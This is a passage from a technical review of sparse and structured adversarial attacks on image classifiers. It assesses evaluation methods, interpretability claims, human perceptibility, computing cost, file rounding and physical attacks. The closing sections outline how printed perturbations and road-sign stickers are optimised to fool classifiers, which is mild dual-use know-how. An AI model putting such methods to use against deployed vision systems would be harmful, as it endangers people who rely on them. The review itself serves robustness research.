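5. Run L1-APGD or the L1 version of AutoAttack at the same limits, and strong L2 and L∞ attacks at theirs. Count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. If an L1 attack and an L∞ attack each fool 40% of images, the share that resists both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.
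6. Check the attack itself. With no limit on distortion, nearly every image should fall. If many survive, the gradients are probably misleading the attack, and the low success rate is no evidence of robustness. Doubling the number of iterations should change little.
7. For a transfer test, vary κ for each attack separately. Report success on the source network as well as on the target, and compare attacks at equal L1 and at equal L2.
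8. Give the implementation, β, the step size, the number of iterations, and whether the threshold includes the step size. Give the number of images too. With 1,000 images, a robust accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about three points either way, and with 100 images by about ten.

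## Whether the perturbed regions explain the classifier

The papers on StrAttack, GSE and ATOS also claim that the regions these attacks change help to explain the classifier. The strongest version of the argument treats a successful attack as a controlled experiment. The attack alters only some pixels and the label changes, so the altered pixels caused the change. An attack that alters a few regions narrows down the cause far more than the Carlini-Wagner attack, which alters nearly every pixel. If no smaller change would have worked, the classifier seems to rely on those regions to tell the two labels apart.

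There is some logic behind this. Suppose that as long as a certain set of pixels keeps its values, the classifier returns "ostrich" whatever values the other pixels take. Every successful attack must then change at least one pixel in that set. Sadiku and colleagues cite 2019 work by Ignatiev and colleagues that illustrates a more general duality of this kind between adversarial examples and explanations, on datasets such as MNIST.

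The claim also fits the way people ask for explanations. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research in philosophy and the social sciences, most authors hold that a why-question asks why one thing happened rather than another, even if the alternative is unstated. In a targeted attack, the target label is the alternative. Changing "ostrich" to "unicycle" is evidence about why the network chose "ostrich" rather than "unicycle", and an attack with another target label may perturb other regions. On ImageNet, StrAttack changed over five times as many entries for the hardest target label as for the easiest, so the regions perturbed for one label cannot represent those for every label.

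### Two maps and a score

Xu and colleagues tested the claim by comparing perturbations with two existing kinds of map, both designed to show which parts of an image matter to a network. The adversarial saliency map comes from JSMA. In the version that Xu and colleagues use, entry i has the value

Mᵢ = ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ · |∂Zₒ/∂xᵢ| if ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ ≥ 0 and ∂Zₒ/∂xᵢ ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise

Here Zₜ is the logit of the target label and Zₒ is the logit of the original label. The value is high where brightening an entry raises Zₜ and lowers Zₒ. In place of Zₒ, JSMA's formula uses the sum of all logits except Zₜ, which is slow to compute with 1,000 labels.

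The class activation map, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2016, applies to networks that end in a particular way. The last convolutional layer produces many small grids of numbers, A₁, A₂ and so on. The network averages each grid and computes the logit of label c as a weighted sum of those averages. Applying the same weights before averaging gives the map:

map for label c at position (u, v) = Σₖ w(c, k) · Aₖ(u, v)

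The logit is the average of this map plus a constant, so the map shows how much each position adds to the logit. In Inception v3, the map has only 8×8 positions. When it is enlarged to the size of the image, each position covers a square about 37 pixels wide, roughly the area of eight of StrAttack's 13×13 groups.

To compare a map with a perturbation, Xu and colleagues turn the map into a mask B, which is 1 where the map exceeds a threshold ν and 0 elsewhere. The interpretability score is then

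‖B ∘ δ‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry. The score is 1 if the whole perturbation lies inside the mask and 0 if none of it does. Here is a small example with the saliency map, in which a Carlini-Wagner perturbation changes each entry in proportion to its effect on the margin between the two logits:

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the target's logit | 3 | −3 | 2 | 4 |
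| Slope of the original's logit | −4 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Saliency | 12 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Change, δ | 0.14 | −0.14 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

With ν at 1, the mask contains entries 1 and 3. Their squared changes add up to 0.0232, half the total of 0.0464, so the score is √0.5, or 0.71. With ν at 5, only entry 1 remains in the mask and the score is 0.65.

The map is flawed because its formula covers only increases. Entry 2 has a saliency of 0, even though darkening it helps the attack exactly as much as brightening entry 1. If a perturbation darkens as much as it brightens, about half of its squared size is therefore left out of the score, however well the attack has chosen its entries. A second map with the signs reversed would fix this.

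### What Xu and colleagues found

With activation maps, the average score over 500 ImageNet examples was 0.77 for StrAttack and 0.65 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. The score is a square root, so roughly 59% of StrAttack's squared perturbation fell inside the mask, compared with 42% for Carlini-Wagner. The gap would be far too large to be due to chance if the examples came from 500 different photographs. It would be weaker evidence if they came from the main experiment, which used 100 photographs with nine target labels each, because results for the same photograph tend to be similar.

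Both numbers are hard to interpret without the area of the mask, which Xu and colleagues do not give. If the mask covers a share p of the image, a perturbation spread evenly over the whole image scores √p. With a mask covering 42% of the image, that would be 0.65, which is also the Carlini-Wagner attack's score. Blocks placed at random would score no more than √p on average, so compactness alone does not explain StrAttack's higher score. But objects in ImageNet photographs are often near the centre, so a fixed block in the middle of every image might also score well. Xu and colleagues report no control that perturbs arbitrary regions, central or otherwise.

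With saliency maps, StrAttack scored only slightly higher than Carlini-Wagner. Xu and colleagues concede that the improvement does not seem significant. They argue that StrAttack achieves it by changing very few pixels, but on ImageNet it changes a fifth of all entries.

They also rely on pictures. When StrAttack turns an ostrich into a unicycle, the changed blocks resemble a unicycle's frame. When it turns a handwritten 4 into a 3, the strongest changes follow the shape of the 3. When it turns a goose into a sorrel horse, the changes are on the goose's head. These examples are suggestive, but the first two match the target and the third matches the original object. If either kind of match counts, many perturbations will pass. The ostrich picture also shows only the total strength of the change in each 13×13 square, so the colours inside a square could look like noise even if the squares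 together resemble a frame.

### How much agreement is built in

The attack and the saliency map both use the gradients of the same logits, so they should agree to some extent even if the gradients are meaningless. Suppose the two logits' gradients are independent draws from the same normal distribution. With ν at 0, the mask covers a quarter of the entries, and a perturbation unrelated to the gradients scores 0.50. A Carlini-Wagner perturbation scores 0.64. Keeping only the most effective fifth of its changes raises the score to 0.68, because entries with a large effect on the margin are more likely to have both slopes in the useful direction.

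So a sparser attack can score slightly higher even when the gradients contain no meaningful regions. StrAttack would gain less in this artificial case because it keeps whole blocks, and large blocks of random numbers are all about equally effective. In a real network, some blocks are much more effective than others, so keeping the best ones should raise the score similarly. A small lead on the saliency-map score is therefore weak evidence that an attack has found anything meaningful.

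Xu and colleagues vary ν from the 30th to the 90th percentile of the saliency values. In the artificial case, three quarters of the values are 0, so every percentile up to the 75th produces the same mask. To avoid confusion, anyone repeating the test should state whether the percentiles include the zeros.

Activation maps of the altered image have a similar problem. Xu and colleagues examined photographs that contain both the original and the target object, such as a pug and a street sign. Both attacks weakened the most active region for the original label and strengthened the region for the target. A logit is the average of its map plus a constant, so if an attack raises the target's logit from 4 to 9, the average of the target's map must rise by 5. Any successful attack therefore has to raise the average of the target's map relative to that of the original label's map. Only the location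 of the change is informative, and the Carlini-Wagner attack produced the effect too.

The maps can be unreliable. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed sanity checks for saliency maps, one of which replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. A map that explains the network should then change completely, but some popular maps hardly changed and looked much like the output of an edge detector. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, a generalisation of the class activation map, did change, which is mildly reassuring about the two maps used here. However, a map that depends on the weights can still highlight the wrong pixels. Each position in Inception v3's last layer also receives information from far outside its own 37-pixel square, so a bright spot on an activation map does not prove that the pixels beneath it caused the response.

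The edge-detector result is also relevant to the pictures. Xu and colleagues observe that StrAttack's changes usually lie on objects or their edges. An edge detector would pick out many of the same places without access to the classifier, so it would make a good control.

Later papers rely on the same kind of evidence. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* uses the saliency-map score and reports that ATOS scores better than StrAttack on all three ordinary networks tested. The homotopy attack scores close to ATOS on CIFAR-10. ATOS also changed far fewer pixels than StrAttack, so part of its lead may come from keeping only the most effective changes. A fairer test would compare the scores at equal numbers of changed pixels.

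Sadiku and colleagues measured how far GSE's perturbations overlap with salient regions, and report greater overlap than for other group-wise attacks and for two ordinary sparse attacks, one by Modas and colleagues and one by Croce and Hein. The comparison with the ordinary sparse attacks is more useful because they also change few pixels but do not favour connected regions, so sparsity alone is less likely to explain GSE's lead. However, high overlap with the regions a map marks as salient does not establish that the classifier used those regions on the original image.

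### A region that flips the label may not have produced it

Suppose a classifier labels a three-pixel image "light" if at least two pixels are white. If all three are white, an attack has to blacken two of them, and any two will work. A sparse attack might blacken the first and second. The third pixel would then look irrelevant, although the classifier uses all three in the same way.

In larger images, this redundancy weakens the argument from guaranteed labels. An attack must change at least one pixel in every set of pixels whose values guarantee the label. But if an attacker could flip the label from any one of 100 separate patches, each such set would have to include a pixel from every patch, so it would be spread over the whole image. Finding one of those patches would reveal very little about the set.

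An attack can even succeed by changing a region that contributed nothing to the original label. Suppose the margin of "ostrich" over "unicycle" is 6x₁ − 20x₂, where the first pixel is white (1) and the second is black (0). The margin is 6, all from the first pixel. The smallest one-pixel attack raises the second pixel by 0.3, which reduces the margin to zero. It changes the pixel to which the margin is most sensitive, which here is different from the pixel that contributed most to the original label.

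This also happens with real photographs. LaVAN, an attack that Karmon and colleagues published in 2018, fooled Inception v3 with visible noise over about 2% of the image, none of it on the main object. That doesn't mean the network had recognised the object from an empty patch of background. StrAttack's penalties favour weaker changes, which may fall on the object more often, but the fact that changing a region can flip the label still doesn't show that the network relied on that region.

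The second pixel does matter in a different sense, since the label is "ostrich" partly because that pixel is black. An explanation can therefore include things missing from the image.

### Robust and non-robust features

Even a region that the classifier does rely on may look meaningless to a person. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues offered an account of why. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. With two labels, written as +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, where y is the correct label. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image:

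average of [ minimum over δ in S of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Suppose one feature averages 0.8 and an attacker can lower it by 0.1, while another averages 0.3 and an attacker can lower it by 0.5. Both are useful on ordinary images, but only the first is robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both.

Ilyas and colleagues supported this with an experiment in which they gave CIFAR-10 images small adversarial changes towards randomly chosen labels, then relabelled each image with its target. Nearly all the labels in this new training set looked wrong to a person, but a network trained on it still labelled about 63% of ordinary test images correctly. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to predict the labels of ordinary images, even though people do not notice them.

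This account predicts that a successful perturbation of an ordinary network can look like noise and lie partly off the object, because it only has to change non-robust features. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* reports results of this kind. In its example, the attack makes ViT-S/16 classify a chickadee as a vacuum cleaner, and the changes are only partly on the bird. The paper concludes that the attack reflects how the model processes the image rather than what is meaningful to a person, and that such networks lack interpretability.

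That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Sadiku and colleagues' claim that GSE perturbs semantically meaningful pixels and so brings human perception and machine interpretation closer. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the network does, and plausible if it makes sense to a person. If an ordinary network depends on non-robust features, a faithful explanation should often look strange. A unicycle-shaped perturbation is plausible, but that isn't evidence that it is faithful.

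The account predicts that attacks on an adversarially trained network will make larger and more recognisable changes, because they have to alter features that survive small changes. However, this prediction depends on S, because a network trained against small L∞ changes may still use features that a few large changes can easily alter.

### Counterfactual explanations on robust models

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input, as small as possible, that would have led to a different result, such as "the bank would have approved the loan if the income had been £2,000 higher". An adversarial image formally fits that description, but a counterfactual explanation must also describe a change that a person can understand. On robust networks, adversarial changes may also meet this requirement.

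*A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* presents ATOS as a way to explain a classifier through the regions the attack perturbs. It supports this with attacks on two photographs, both without a target and with the hardest target label. The two robust networks, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, withstand AutoAttack on 58.2% and 59.6% of images. The paper describes FWnucl's changes as noise-like and StrAttack's as less consistently meaningful than ATOS's, particularly on a picture of a slug. It describes GSE's changes as more meaningful than StrAttack's but reports that GSE sometimes fails to change the label.

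Two photographs can show that ATOS sometimes produces recognisable changes, but not how often. The attack's own designers also made the judgements. More encouragingly, ATOS made different changes on the two networks when given the same photograph and the same target, "snail". An explanation of a classifier should vary with the classifier. However, the difference could also come from the optimisation, and repeated runs on one network would show whether it does.

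Without a target, ATOS aims at whichever wrong label the network currently assigns the highest probability. It changed each label to one with a similar meaning, which the paper describes as the attack identifying the semantically closest label. This result reflects the network's own ranking of the labels, which anyone could read from its output without running an attack.

### Contrastive explanations with the elastic-net penalty

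*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses the elastic net more directly for explanation. It adapts EAD's penalty and optimiser to find two things for each input. A pertinent positive is a small part of the input that is enough on its own to give the same label. A pertinent negative is a small addition that would change the label, so its absence helps to explain the label. The terms come from medicine. Cough, cold and fever could indicate flu or pneumonia, and the absence of sputum and chills points to flu.

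To find a pertinent negative, the method solves

minimise c · f(x₀ + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂², where δ may only add to the image

Here f is the untargeted Carlini-Wagner loss and AE is an auto-encoder trained on ordinary images. The auto-encoder reconstructs ordinary images better than unusual ones, so the last term favours realistic results. When γ = 0, the problem is an untargeted EAD attack that can only add content to the image. On MNIST, where black is empty background, the attack can only brighten pixels.

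For a pertinent positive, δ can contain only what is already in the image, and the network sees δ by itself:

minimise c · f′(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖δ − AE(δ)‖₂²

The loss f′ works in the opposite direction to f and falls until the original label scores highest. The penalty now applies to what remains of the image, so the L1 term removes every part that isn't needed for that label.

Dhurandhar and colleagues solve both problems with EAD's optimiser and keep its threshold, which omits the step size. With their β of 0.1 and starting step size of 0.01, the effective L1 weight therefore starts at 10, a hundred times the starting weight in the published EAD experiments.

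In one MNIST example, the pertinent positive for a handwritten 3 is a set of strokes that look like a 3. The pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top that, if added, would turn the 3 into a 5. Saliency and activation maps highlight parts of the existing image and are not designed to propose a missing stroke. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual explanation, so methods for finding counterfactuals also find pertinent negatives.

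The auto-encoder again raises the tension between faithful and plausible explanations. Without it, the pertinent positive for a handwritten 2 was a small part of the tail; adding it thickened the tail and included more of the curve. Dhurandhar and colleagues call the second version more interpretable, but note that the classifier's confidence was the same. If the small piece of tail is enough for the network, the extra strokes make the explanation look more plausible but don't better describe what the network needs.

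A pertinent positive is enough for the label only in the sense that the classifier assigns the same label when every other pixel is black. It does not guarantee the label for other backgrounds, whereas the sets in the duality argument would. A pertinent negative is one addition that changes the label, and there may be others.

Dhurandhar and colleagues went further than the papers on StrAttack and ATOS by asking people. Experts judged explanations for 45 invoices that a network had classified as low, medium or high risk. In one example, the network rated an invoice as medium risk because the vendor was registered with the company but the goods were on a list of risky commodities. The pertinent negative was that the vendor did not appear on a government list of suspect businesses. The experts' acceptance rates were:

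| Method | Features present | Features absent |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive method | 90.3% | 94.7% |
| LRP | 88.2% | – |
| LIME | 86.6% | – |

LRP and LIME are established methods for scoring how much each input feature contributes to a result. The contrastive method beat them by only one or two invoices out of 45, which is not good evidence of an advantage. The high acceptance of pertinent negatives is more interesting, because the other methods do not produce them. But the experts judged whether the explanations suited the classifications, which tests plausibility. They could not see whether the network had used the features in the explanations.

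In a second check, all the pertinent positives kept the original label and all the pertinent negatives changed it. This was guaranteed, because the algorithm only accepts solutions that do so. In a third experiment, Dhurandhar and colleagues explained a classifier that separates brain scans of autistic and non-autistic people, and took agreement with earlier findings about autism as support for the method. That classifier was right only 61% of the time, on two groups of almost equal size. A faithful explanation of a classifier that is so often wrong need not agree with what is known about autism.

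### Experiments that would support the claim

The most urgent need is for a control. StrAttack's refinement step accepts any fixed pattern of pixels, so a researcher could run it inside the regions that StrAttack chose and inside others of the same area and shape: random ones, a block in the centre, and the strongest edges. If the loss were linear, the smallest L2 change inside a region R that closes a margin m would be

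m / ‖g_R‖₂

where g_R contains the effects of the entries in R. If the control regions need only 10% more distortion than StrAttack's, the choice of region hardly matters. If they need three times as much, the attack has found places where the network is unusually sensitive.

Sensitivity to changes in a region does not show that the network used that region to classify the original image. To test this, the researcher could cover the same regions in the unaltered photograph and measure how much the margin between the original and target labels falls, again compared with control regions. Because a grey rectangle is an unusual input, the test should use several fillings, such as blurring, the average colour and a plausible continuation of the background.

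A stronger test would compare the changed regions with the features a network is known to use. One could train a classifier on photographs in which a small coloured square in one corner determines the label, and check that the rest of the image does not affect its output. A good explanation must then single out the square. A harder version would put the same square in two corners and train the network so that either square is enough to determine the label. An attack that removes evidence would have to alter both squares, whereas one that adds evidence for the target might leave both alone.

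The regions should also change when, and only when, the explanation should. Restarting the attack or moving StrAttack's grid by a few pixels should change them little, but switching to a network that uses the square in the other corner should change them completely.

Researchers could test whether the explanations help people by showing one group the regions from a structured attack, a second group the regions from a Carlini-Wagner attack reduced to the same area, and a third group random regions. Each group would then predict how the classifier labels new, edited photographs, such as one with the goose's head covered. If the first group predicted best, that would be evidence that the structured attack's regions are useful as well as visually appealing.

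## Visibility, computing cost and use in the physical world

Whether people notice a few large changes more or less than many small ones is an empirical question, but designers of sparse attacks have mostly relied on norms and example images to answer it. Sharma and Chen show a few digits as evidence that EAD causes little visual distortion. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* calls almost all of ATOS's perturbations imperceptible because the largest change averages less than 0.07 (18 levels). Xu and colleagues present StrAttack as a compromise between changing every pixel a little and changing a few pixels a lot. None of the three papers reports a test with human viewers.

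### Small norms and similar pictures

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that a small Lp distance between two images is neither necessary nor sufficient for them to look alike. It is not necessary because slightly rotating or shifting a photograph barely affects how it looks but changes nearly every pixel value. In two CIFAR-10 examples, at least 3,010 of 3,072 values changed and the L2 distance was at least 15.8.

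To show that it is not sufficient, they ran three online studies with 399 people in total. Each person labelled 25 images from one of three sets: unaltered images, images altered to fool only a network, and images altered by a similar amount but designed to mislead people too. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Norm and dataset | Size of the change | Unaltered | Fools the network only | Designed to mislead people too |
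|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4% to 5% of pixels | 95 | 97 | 3 |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93 | 89 | 57 |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91 | 79 | 36 |

In the L0 study, which is the most relevant to sparse attacks, JSMA changed about 38 of a digit's 784 pixels, and people still read the digits correctly. A member of the research team then edited the same digits by hand, changing about 35 pixels, and people almost always read them as other digits. Limiting the number of changed pixels therefore doesn't ensure that an image stays recognisable.

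People can notice stray dots and still read the digit, so the 97% figure does not show that JSMA's changes were invisible. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on the label is only a proxy for similarity. The L2 result also concerns much larger changes than these attacks usually make, since an L2 distance of 6 is 17 times StrAttack's average on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues cite the Sharif paper as a reason to look beyond the usual norms, but their group penalty is a sum of L2 norms, so it doesn't guarantee similarity either.

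### When people notice a change

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) provides the most useful measurements of how visible sparse perturbations are. Participants looked at a photograph of 299×299 pixels and pressed a key to strengthen a hidden change one step at a time, stopping when they could just see it. In most trials, each step made the selected dark entries one level brighter and the selected light ones one level darker. The analysis covers 42 people who passed an attention check. The table gives some of the median thresholds, with the norms recalculated for pixel values between 0 and 1. L3 is the cube root of the sum of the cubed absolute changes.

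| Photograph and change | Entries | Change when just visible, in levels | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda, 96 scattered pixels | 288 | 31 | 2.1 | 0.80 |
| Panda, central 101×101 square | 30,603 | 6 | 4.1 | 0.74 |
| Panda, every pixel | 268,203 | 9.5 | 19.3 | 2.40 |
| Panda, fast gradient perturbation | 268,203 | about 4 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Cat, central 8×12 rectangle | 288 | 35 | 2.3 | 0.91 |
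| Cat, central 101×101 square | 30,603 | 12 | 8.2 | 1.47 |
| Cat, red channel of 288 scattered pixels | 288 | 62 | 4.1 | 1.61 |
| Cat, red channel of 288 pixels around the eyes | 288 | 37 | 2.5 | 0.96 |

If a norm matched human perception, its column would contain nearly the same number for each photograph. None of the norms tested did. L3 came closest, though its thresholds here still differ by a factor of three. It also matched perception better than structural similarity (SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern) and a distance based on Inception v3's last hidden layer.

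The last two rows suggest that concentrating changes on objects can make an attack easier to notice. Both involve the same number of changed red entries, but people noticed the changes around the cat's eyes at 37 levels and the scattered ones at 62. Because people tend to look at eyes, the comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to clustering. Isolated changes can be surprisingly hard to see. When only one entry changed, many participants gave up after reaching 128 levels, half the full range.

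Sen and colleagues did not test EAD or StrAttack, but the published norms allow a rough comparison. For any perturbation, the cube of L3 is at least L2⁴/L1 and at most L∞ · L2². Treating the average ImageNet norms as if they came from one image gives these ranges:

| Attack | L2 | Possible L3 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.705 | 0.10 to 0.25 |
| StrAttack | 1.06 | 0.20 to 0.44 |
| EAD, elastic-net rule | 1.563 | 0.44 to 0.84 |
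| EAD, L1 rule | 1.598 | 0.54 to 0.91 |

On this estimate, Carlini-Wagner and StrAttack perturbations are typically below all eight thresholds, whereas EAD's might reach the lowest ones. EAD's much smaller L1 is therefore no reason to expect its changes to be harder to see, and they may well be easier to see. The estimate covers random target labels, so perturbations for hard targets could be more visible. Someone who sees only the altered image would probably notice less than the participants, who were looking for a change and could return to the original photograph.

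Sen and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the claim that ATOS's changes are imperceptible. A maximum change of 18 levels would exceed the thresholds for both 101×101 squares. ATOS usually changes a smaller area, and does so unevenly, so its perturbations may still be hard to see, but L∞ alone is not enough to show that they are.

Other evidence on how visible sparse changes are comes from example images. Croce and Hein, in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), show that changed pixels are easy to see against a uniform background or along horizontal and vertical edges, even when their colour resembles that of their neighbours. One version of their attack avoids these places. Modas and colleagues, in *SparseFool* (2018), describe their sparsest perturbations as imperceptible or negligible, but say the noise can become quite visible as the number of changed pixels grows.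 Both observations are plausible, but they are the researchers' own judgements of their examples.

Larger studies of human viewers have mostly tested other attacks. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) asked 18 people to compare 360 adversarial images with the originals. They used six attacks, including Carlini-Wagner but no sparse or regional attack, with settings chosen to produce changes ranging from invisible to very annoying. SSIM scores correlated with the ratings at 0.94. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports the same correlation for a distance based on AlexNet's internal responses. That study covered L2, L∞, compression, distortion and recolouring attacks.

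These high correlations may not hold for sparse perturbations. In the study by Sen and colleagues, where the changes ranged from one entry to the whole image, SSIM did worse than L3. A smaller study with 20 people, *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), found that ranking adversarial images by L1 gave a different order from human judgement.

A direct test of whether people notice these attacks would be fairly cheap. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a suitable design, in which 330 people each saw 50 images and judged whether each one had been altered. Researchers could use the same design with unaltered photographs and images that EAD, StrAttack and the Carlini-Wagner attack produced for the same target labels, all rounded to 8 bits.

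### Counting gradients

Nearly all the computing time of a white-box attack on a large network goes into running the network forwards and backwards to obtain gradients. The number of gradients is therefore a better guide to cost than the complexity of the other steps. For one image and one target label, the settings discussed so far allow up to:

| Attack and settings | Gradients |
|---|---|
| PGD, as used to train the MNIST challenge model | 40 |
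| EAD, Torchattacks defaults | 900 |
| ATOS, one pass of ten stages | 2,000 |
| EAD, published settings | 9,000 |
| EAD, Araujo's defaults | 90,000 |
| Carlini-Wagner, comparison of losses | 200,000 |

If each gradient takes 5 milliseconds per image, EAD with the published settings needs 45 seconds per image, or 12.5 hours for 1,000 images. Trying three values of β takes 37.5 hours, and attacking nine target labels instead of one raises that to 337.5 hours. EAD also needs an extra forward pass at each iteration, because it computes the gradient at the extrapolated point y but checks the label at x.

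Most of EAD's computing time goes to searching for the constant c and running many iterations, as in the Carlini-Wagner attack. The soft thresholding that handles the L1 penalty adds almost no time. Computing fewer gradients is an advantage only if the attack's results are equally good.

### Reported run times

*A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* is the only one of these papers to compare the run times of several structured attacks. It doesn't state the unit, so only the ratios are informative. Each cell gives the time for the untargeted attack, then for the hardest label:

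| Attack | Small CIFAR-10 network | ResNet152 | ViT-S/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FWnucl | 0.05, 0.05 | 6.9, 6.9 | 3.6, 3.1 |
| GSE | 1.4, 1.8 | 5.1, 5.9 | 1.4, 2.6 |
| ATOS | 0.29, 0.30 | 6.1, 6.2 | 3.3, 3.3 |
| StrAttack | 0.16, 0.17 | 11.6, 11.6 | 4.9, 4.9 |
| ATOS with L∞ term | 0.13, 0.13 | 6.5, 12.4 | 5.7, 10.1 |
| Homotopy | 199, 581 | – | – |

The paper overstates ATOS's speed when it claims that ATOS is the fastest or nearly the fastest in every case. On ViT-S/16, GSE took less than half as long as ATOS in the untargeted test, and the L∞ version of ATOS took twice as long as StrAttack with the hardest label. The speed ranking also depends on the network. GSE was about five times slower than ATOS on the small network but slightly faster on ResNet152. FWnucl's short times are less useful than they look because the attack often failed.

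The homotopy attack took more than 1,000 times as long as StrAttack, so the ATOS comparison omits it on ImageNet. It can be run there, however, as Zhu and colleagues did. Part of the gap may come from the software, for example if one program processes images one at a time and another in large batches. A limit ε that is too tight for many images would also waste a lot of time.

### Memory for overlapping groups

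The copies that StrAttack keeps for overlapping groups take up much more memory as the stride shrinks. The number of groups is roughly the square of the image width divided by the stride, so halving the stride roughly quadruples the memory. These are the amounts for a 299×299 colour image with 13×13 masks, in single precision:

| Stride | Groups | Full-size copies | Copies stored only inside their groups |
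|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2,304 | 2.5 GB | 4.7 MB |
| 3 | 9,216 | 9.9 GB | 19 MB |
| 1 | 82,369 | 88 GB | 167 MB |

These figures exclude the multipliers and grow in proportion to the number of images attacked at once. Non-overlapping groups need only one copy in total, which takes about 1 MB.

ATOS avoids this problem because its penalty is smooth. Its gradient requires only one number per window, which depends on the sum of the squared changes inside. The ImageNet experiments use 16×16 windows with a stride of 2, which gives 11,025 windows on a 224×224 image. Overlap still adds computation, and the work needed for the penalty grows with n²/s² for windows of width n and stride s. Here, each pixel away from the border belongs to 64 windows.

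### Changes that do not survive saving

Suppose an entry has the value 100 in an 8-bit file, or about 0.3922 on the 0-to-1 scale. This is what happens to small changes when a program saves the image by rounding, or by truncating, which simply drops the fraction:

| Change | Value before saving | After rounding | After truncating |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.0015 | 100.38 | 100 | 100 |
| +0.0025 | 100.64 | 101 | 100 |
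| −0.0005 | 99.87 | 100 | 99 |
| −0.0025 | 99.36 | 99 | 99 |

Rounding pixel values to 8 bits erases changes smaller than half a level (0.00196 on a 0-to-1 scale). Truncating is worse, because it erases increases of almost a full level and turns tiny decreases into decreases of a full level, which darkens the image overall.

If the rounding errors are spread evenly between minus half a level and plus half a level, their L2 norm is about 0.0011 times the square root of the number of changed entries. For StrAttack's 52,328 entries, that is 0.26, a quarter of the perturbation's L2 norm. For an EAD perturbation that changes 2,000 entries, it is 0.05, or about 3%. For a Carlini-Wagner perturbation, it is between 0.5 and 0.6, nearly as large as the perturbation itself. Resistance to rounding is therefore a practical advantage of sparsity.

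The check has to use the saved file, not just rounded values in memory:

1. Resize the original photograph to the classifier's input size and round it to whole levels before the attack. Otherwise, saving will alter entries that the attack left unchanged.
2. Save the clipped and rounded adversarial image in a lossless format such as PNG, reload it and classify it again.
3. Calculate L0, L1, L2 and L∞ from the reloaded image.

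An attack may survive conversion to PNG but not to JPEG, so JPEG needs a separate test. JPEG represents each 8×8 block of pixels as a sum of wave patterns and rounds their strengths, which discards fine detail. If one pixel becomes 60 levels brighter, no pattern's strength changes by more than 15, and strong compression can remove much of that change.

### From a file to an object

Attacking a camera's view of a real object is much harder than altering a file. A perturbation spread over every pixel includes background, such as sky and road, that the attacker cannot repaint. A perturbation confined to a compact region can be applied as a sticker, and it also survives changes in distance better. If the object moves twice as far away, each camera pixel covers the area that four did before. A single pixel that was 0.24 brighter than its surroundings is then only 0.06 brighter, while the inside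 of a large uniform patch keeps its full contrast.

StrAttack's regions only partly fit this description. Its changes inside a 13×13 block need not be uniform, and if they alternate between +0.1 and −0.1 from pixel to pixel, they cancel out completely at twice the distance. The many blocks it changes in an ImageNet photograph may also be far apart or lie in the background. StrAttack makes small changes to the colours of one photograph, so the perturbation is correct only for that photograph's position, camera setting and lighting.

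The original papers on EAD and StrAttack do not test printing, lighting or viewpoint, so their success rates apply only to digital images. Perturbations that are spread out can still survive printing. Kurakin and colleagues printed whole adversarial photographs and photographed the prints with a phone, and many still fooled the classifier. But images from the single-step fast gradient method survived better than those from the more finely optimised iterative method. An attack that finds the smallest perturbation for one exact image may therefore be a poor choice for physical use.

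Physical attacks deal with this by optimising over many views at once:

minimise over p the average over T of f(T(x, p), t)

Here p is the pattern to print, and T applies it to an image x with a random position, size, angle and brightness. The pattern has to work on average across these variations, so it usually needs stronger and simpler changes than one made for a single view.

Adversarial patches go furthest in this direction because they are not meant to be invisible. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) contrasts the usual small perturbations with the clearly visible patch of Brown and colleagues, which makes a classifier return the same label for any picture it is placed on. Xu and colleagues distinguish StrAttack from such patches because it is meant to be imperceptible. Imperceptibility is a sensible goal for studying a classifier, but it is a disadvantage for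 a sticker, which must be strong enough for a camera to record. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) lists stickers, fake eyeglasses and 3D-printed objects as attacks that are difficult to specify mathematically, so a norm limit is a poor description of what a physical attacker can do.

The best-known study of stickers on road signs used a sparse penalty only to decide where to put the stickers. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues first optimised a perturbation over the whole surface of a sign with an L1 penalty. They then placed sticker-shaped masks where the changes were strongest and optimised the perturbation again inside the masks, using an L2 penalty and photographs taken from different distances and angles. With black and white stickers on a stop sign, the classifier returned the chosen wrong label for every photograph in the laboratory test and for 84.8%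 of video frames from a moving car.

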